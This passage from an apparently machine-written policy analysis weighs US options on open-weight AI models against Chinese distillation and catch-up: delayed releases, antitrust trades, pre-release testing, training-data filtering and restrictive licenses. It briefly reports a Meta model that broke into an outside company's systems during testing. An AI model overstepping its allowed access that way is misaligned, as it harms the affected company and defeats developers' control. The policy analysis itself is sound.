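0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 = 0.110

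or about 11 percent. Extending the window forever would raise it only to 11.1 percent, because the adversary nearly always finds a substitute first. With the rates Commey uses as a baseline elsewhere (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year window would succeed about 70 percent of the time. How fast the defenders work therefore matters more than how long the window lasts, and Commey recommends tying the release to milestones such as tested patches instead of a date.

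A software repair still protects a company after attackers get the model, so finishing the repair a day before they get it can be enough. An American competitive lead over Moonshot, however, is valuable only while it lasts, so the useful measure of a delay is how many months it adds to that lead.

Commey doesn't calculate this, but the same assumptions give an answer. If a Chinese lab finds substitutes at rate λ, a delay of τ years makes it wait an extra

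(1 − e^(−λτ))/λ years

on average. The table uses λ = 4, an average search of three months, which is roughly Fable 5.2's lead over K3.1 Pro.

| Delay before publishing weights | Average extra wait for the Chinese lab |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 months |
| 6 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | 2.9 months |
| Never published | 3.0 months |

Extending the delay from six months to a year would add about ten days to China's wait but make American users wait another half year. These figures assume that the Chinese lab has no equivalent model when the delay starts. A six-month delay on Ergo would have made American companies wait half a year while barely slowing Chinese labs, which already had K3.1 Pro.

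The hosted launch that starts the delay also gives Chinese labs a model to distill. Keeping the model private would prevent this, but American customers couldn't use it either. A company could also start the delay early by quietly offering a preliminary version to a few customers, unless the government decided how different a later version had to be to count as a new model.

### Antitrust protection in return for releases

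The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese theft and distillation. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed that any lab using this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

Antitrust law limits how closely competitors may cooperate. According to Just Security, the law is unclear enough that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact counterparts at rival labs about security problems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all described this as an obstacle, and it may be worse for startups with fewer lawyers.

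The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable. A company that builds a product on an American open model can't be sure a better version will follow. The institute adds that the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. A release schedule would address the unpredictability, and cooperation between labs might reduce the fear of distillation.

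The trade's effect on Chinese catch-up is hard to predict. After OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defenses in the autumn of 2026, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Sharing information about suspicious accounts among all four companies would make that switch harder. But Moonshot could then download the models they published under the trade and distill those without an account. This would help Moonshot little if the labs released year-old models weaker than K3.1 Pro, but a lot if they released models close to their best.

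The trade's main weakness is that a lab can refuse it. A lab that publishes weights loses much of its pricing power, and antitrust protection may not be worth that loss. OpenAI and Anthropic might also hope to win the protection from Congress without giving anything in return. If they did accept, the trade's effect would depend heavily on how it defined a "capable" model, since a lab could satisfy a loose definition with a model that few people wanted.

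Other policies would use money to encourage releases. Hedlin wants the government to promise to pay any American lab that delivers a frontier open-weight model meeting set performance and safety standards. He estimates this would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $152 million behind the Ai2 project. He also wants federal agencies to prefer American open models when they need to customize a model or run it themselves.

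Hedlin also proposes that closed labs sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. Anthropic, for example, could let Reflection AI train on Claude's answers for a fee. This could improve American open models quickly. But once Reflection AI published the resulting model, Chinese labs could study and distill some of Claude's abilities from it for as long as they liked, so Anthropic would probably charge a high price or refuse.

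### The same tests for open and closed models

Mandatory testing would require a developer to show that a capable model is safe enough before releasing it in any form. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision and shouldn't excuse a developer from the tests. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason for it to face less scrutiny.

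Dario Amodei takes a similar position in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, proposing tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting against their developers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the government should use tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, rather than assume in advance that they are.

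President Trump signed an order on June 3, 2026 calling for a voluntary federal framework for testing advanced models before release. The version officials showed companies on August 4 covered only closed models, not open-weight ones, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The models also had to have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review, a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

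The exemption may not have lasted. In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that officials were leaving room for further action on open models, and that Reflection AI had pitched the administration a framework for them. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. It is unclear whether it did, because the testing framework is secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

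Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost." Any boost was probably small. The program was voluntary and depended on companies wanting the government's goodwill, so Moonshot was unlikely to submit K3 whether or not the rules covered it. The exemption did more for American open-weight developers, who avoided a month's wait.

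Developers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they were no more useful for weapons or hacking than existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release. Opponents say testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterward. Testing without safeguards answers them better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is only partly convincing, because a hosted provider can watch for such attempts and close the account.

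With this kind of testing, the same test can have different results for hosted and open-weight releases. Suppose a model without safeguards can break into corporate networks. The developer might safely offer it as a hosted service that blocks such requests and reports users who make them, but could not safely publish the weights, because those protections would not come with them.

Tests for misuse would slow Chinese developers only as a side effect. A model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills would probably fail the tests for open release, so Chinese labs would not get its weights. But a model without dangerous skills would pass, after a delay of perhaps a month, even if it helped Moonshot enormously. Adding a test for competitive value would, in effect, make the program a moving threshold.

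MacCarthy would ban models that fail the tests and enforce the ban through hosting sites and American cloud services. That would keep a banned model away from most ordinary companies, though not from a Chinese lab that already had a copy. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach developers and data centers abroad. He and Amodei both conclude that testing needs China's cooperation to work fully. MacCarthy thinks the United States could get that cooperation by making the tests a condition of selling any model in the American market.

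There is also a domestic objection, which is that large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios reports that David Sacks has warned of this kind of regulatory capture. OpenAI can afford a testing department, but a new developer of open models might not. Exempting weaker models would help most startups, but not one like Reflection AI that aims for the frontier.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

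A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the most dangerous material by removing it from the training data. Fine-tuning can quickly undo a trained refusal because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model.

Removing dangerous documents from training data may work well for biology. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that models learn these from particular documents. It cites research in which removing documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons made models worse at harmful tasks while leaving unrelated abilities intact. But a model that reasons well might infer some of what the developer removed, and the line between dangerous and ordinary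 biology is hard to draw.

Filtering probably works less well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a browser already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Removing published attack code might make the model worse at attacks, but removing everything relevant would ruin it as a programming assistant. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 both at hacking and in general, as one would expect if the two abilities mostly improve together.

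Filtering training data would have almost no effect on Chinese catch-up, because most commercial uses don't need the knowledge it removes. A military laboratory might lose some useful knowledge, but it could fine-tune the model on its own documents.

Filtering American models does not protect anyone from unfiltered Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the United States to develop better ways to remove dangerous abilities from models and share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Because filtering barely affects competition, American and Chinese developers could share the methods without giving up much of an advantage.

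For the same reason, Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points to protections outside the models. It argues that someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and that existing controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, already make this harder. Those controls work whichever country's model the attacker uses. They may become less effective as models get better at teaching laboratory skills, so they are not a complete substitute for filtering.

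### Licenses that exclude named users

A developer could publish its weights under a license that bars companies, armed forces or countries from using them. Meta banned military use of Llama, but Chinese researchers still used it to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Özcan and colleagues conclude that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what a license permits.

A license works only if the developer can detect a violation and sue in a court the violator has to obey. Suppose Amazon's license for Ergo barred Alibaba from using the model. If Alibaba sold access to Ergo from a data center in California, Amazon would notice and could ask an American judge to stop it. If Alibaba instead used Ergo in Hangzhou to write training examples for the next Qwen, Amazon would probably never find out. Even if it did, it would have to persuade a Chinese court to rule against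 one of China's largest companies. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is also unsettled, which would make it harder to win a claim against someone who never agreed to the license.

Restrictions would be even harder to enforce against the Chinese army, because it has no American business to lose. ChatBIT became publicly known only because its developers described it in a paper.

A license that named Moonshot as an excluded user could still help the government. If evidence later showed that Moonshot had distilled the model, American officials would have a clearer basis for sanctions than under a permissive license. They would still need that evidence, which has been the weak part of their case against Moonshot so far.

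These terms would create legal work for American users. A company with a Chinese subsidiary or customer would need to check whether it could use the model, and some would choose K3.1 Pro or a model under the simpler Apache license instead. The developer would also take a risk, because weights that can't be shared with Chinese companies would probably not count as published under the export rules. Amazon might then need government permission for downloads in Canada or Japan. A lab in Shenzhen could still get the file from anyone willing to break the license.
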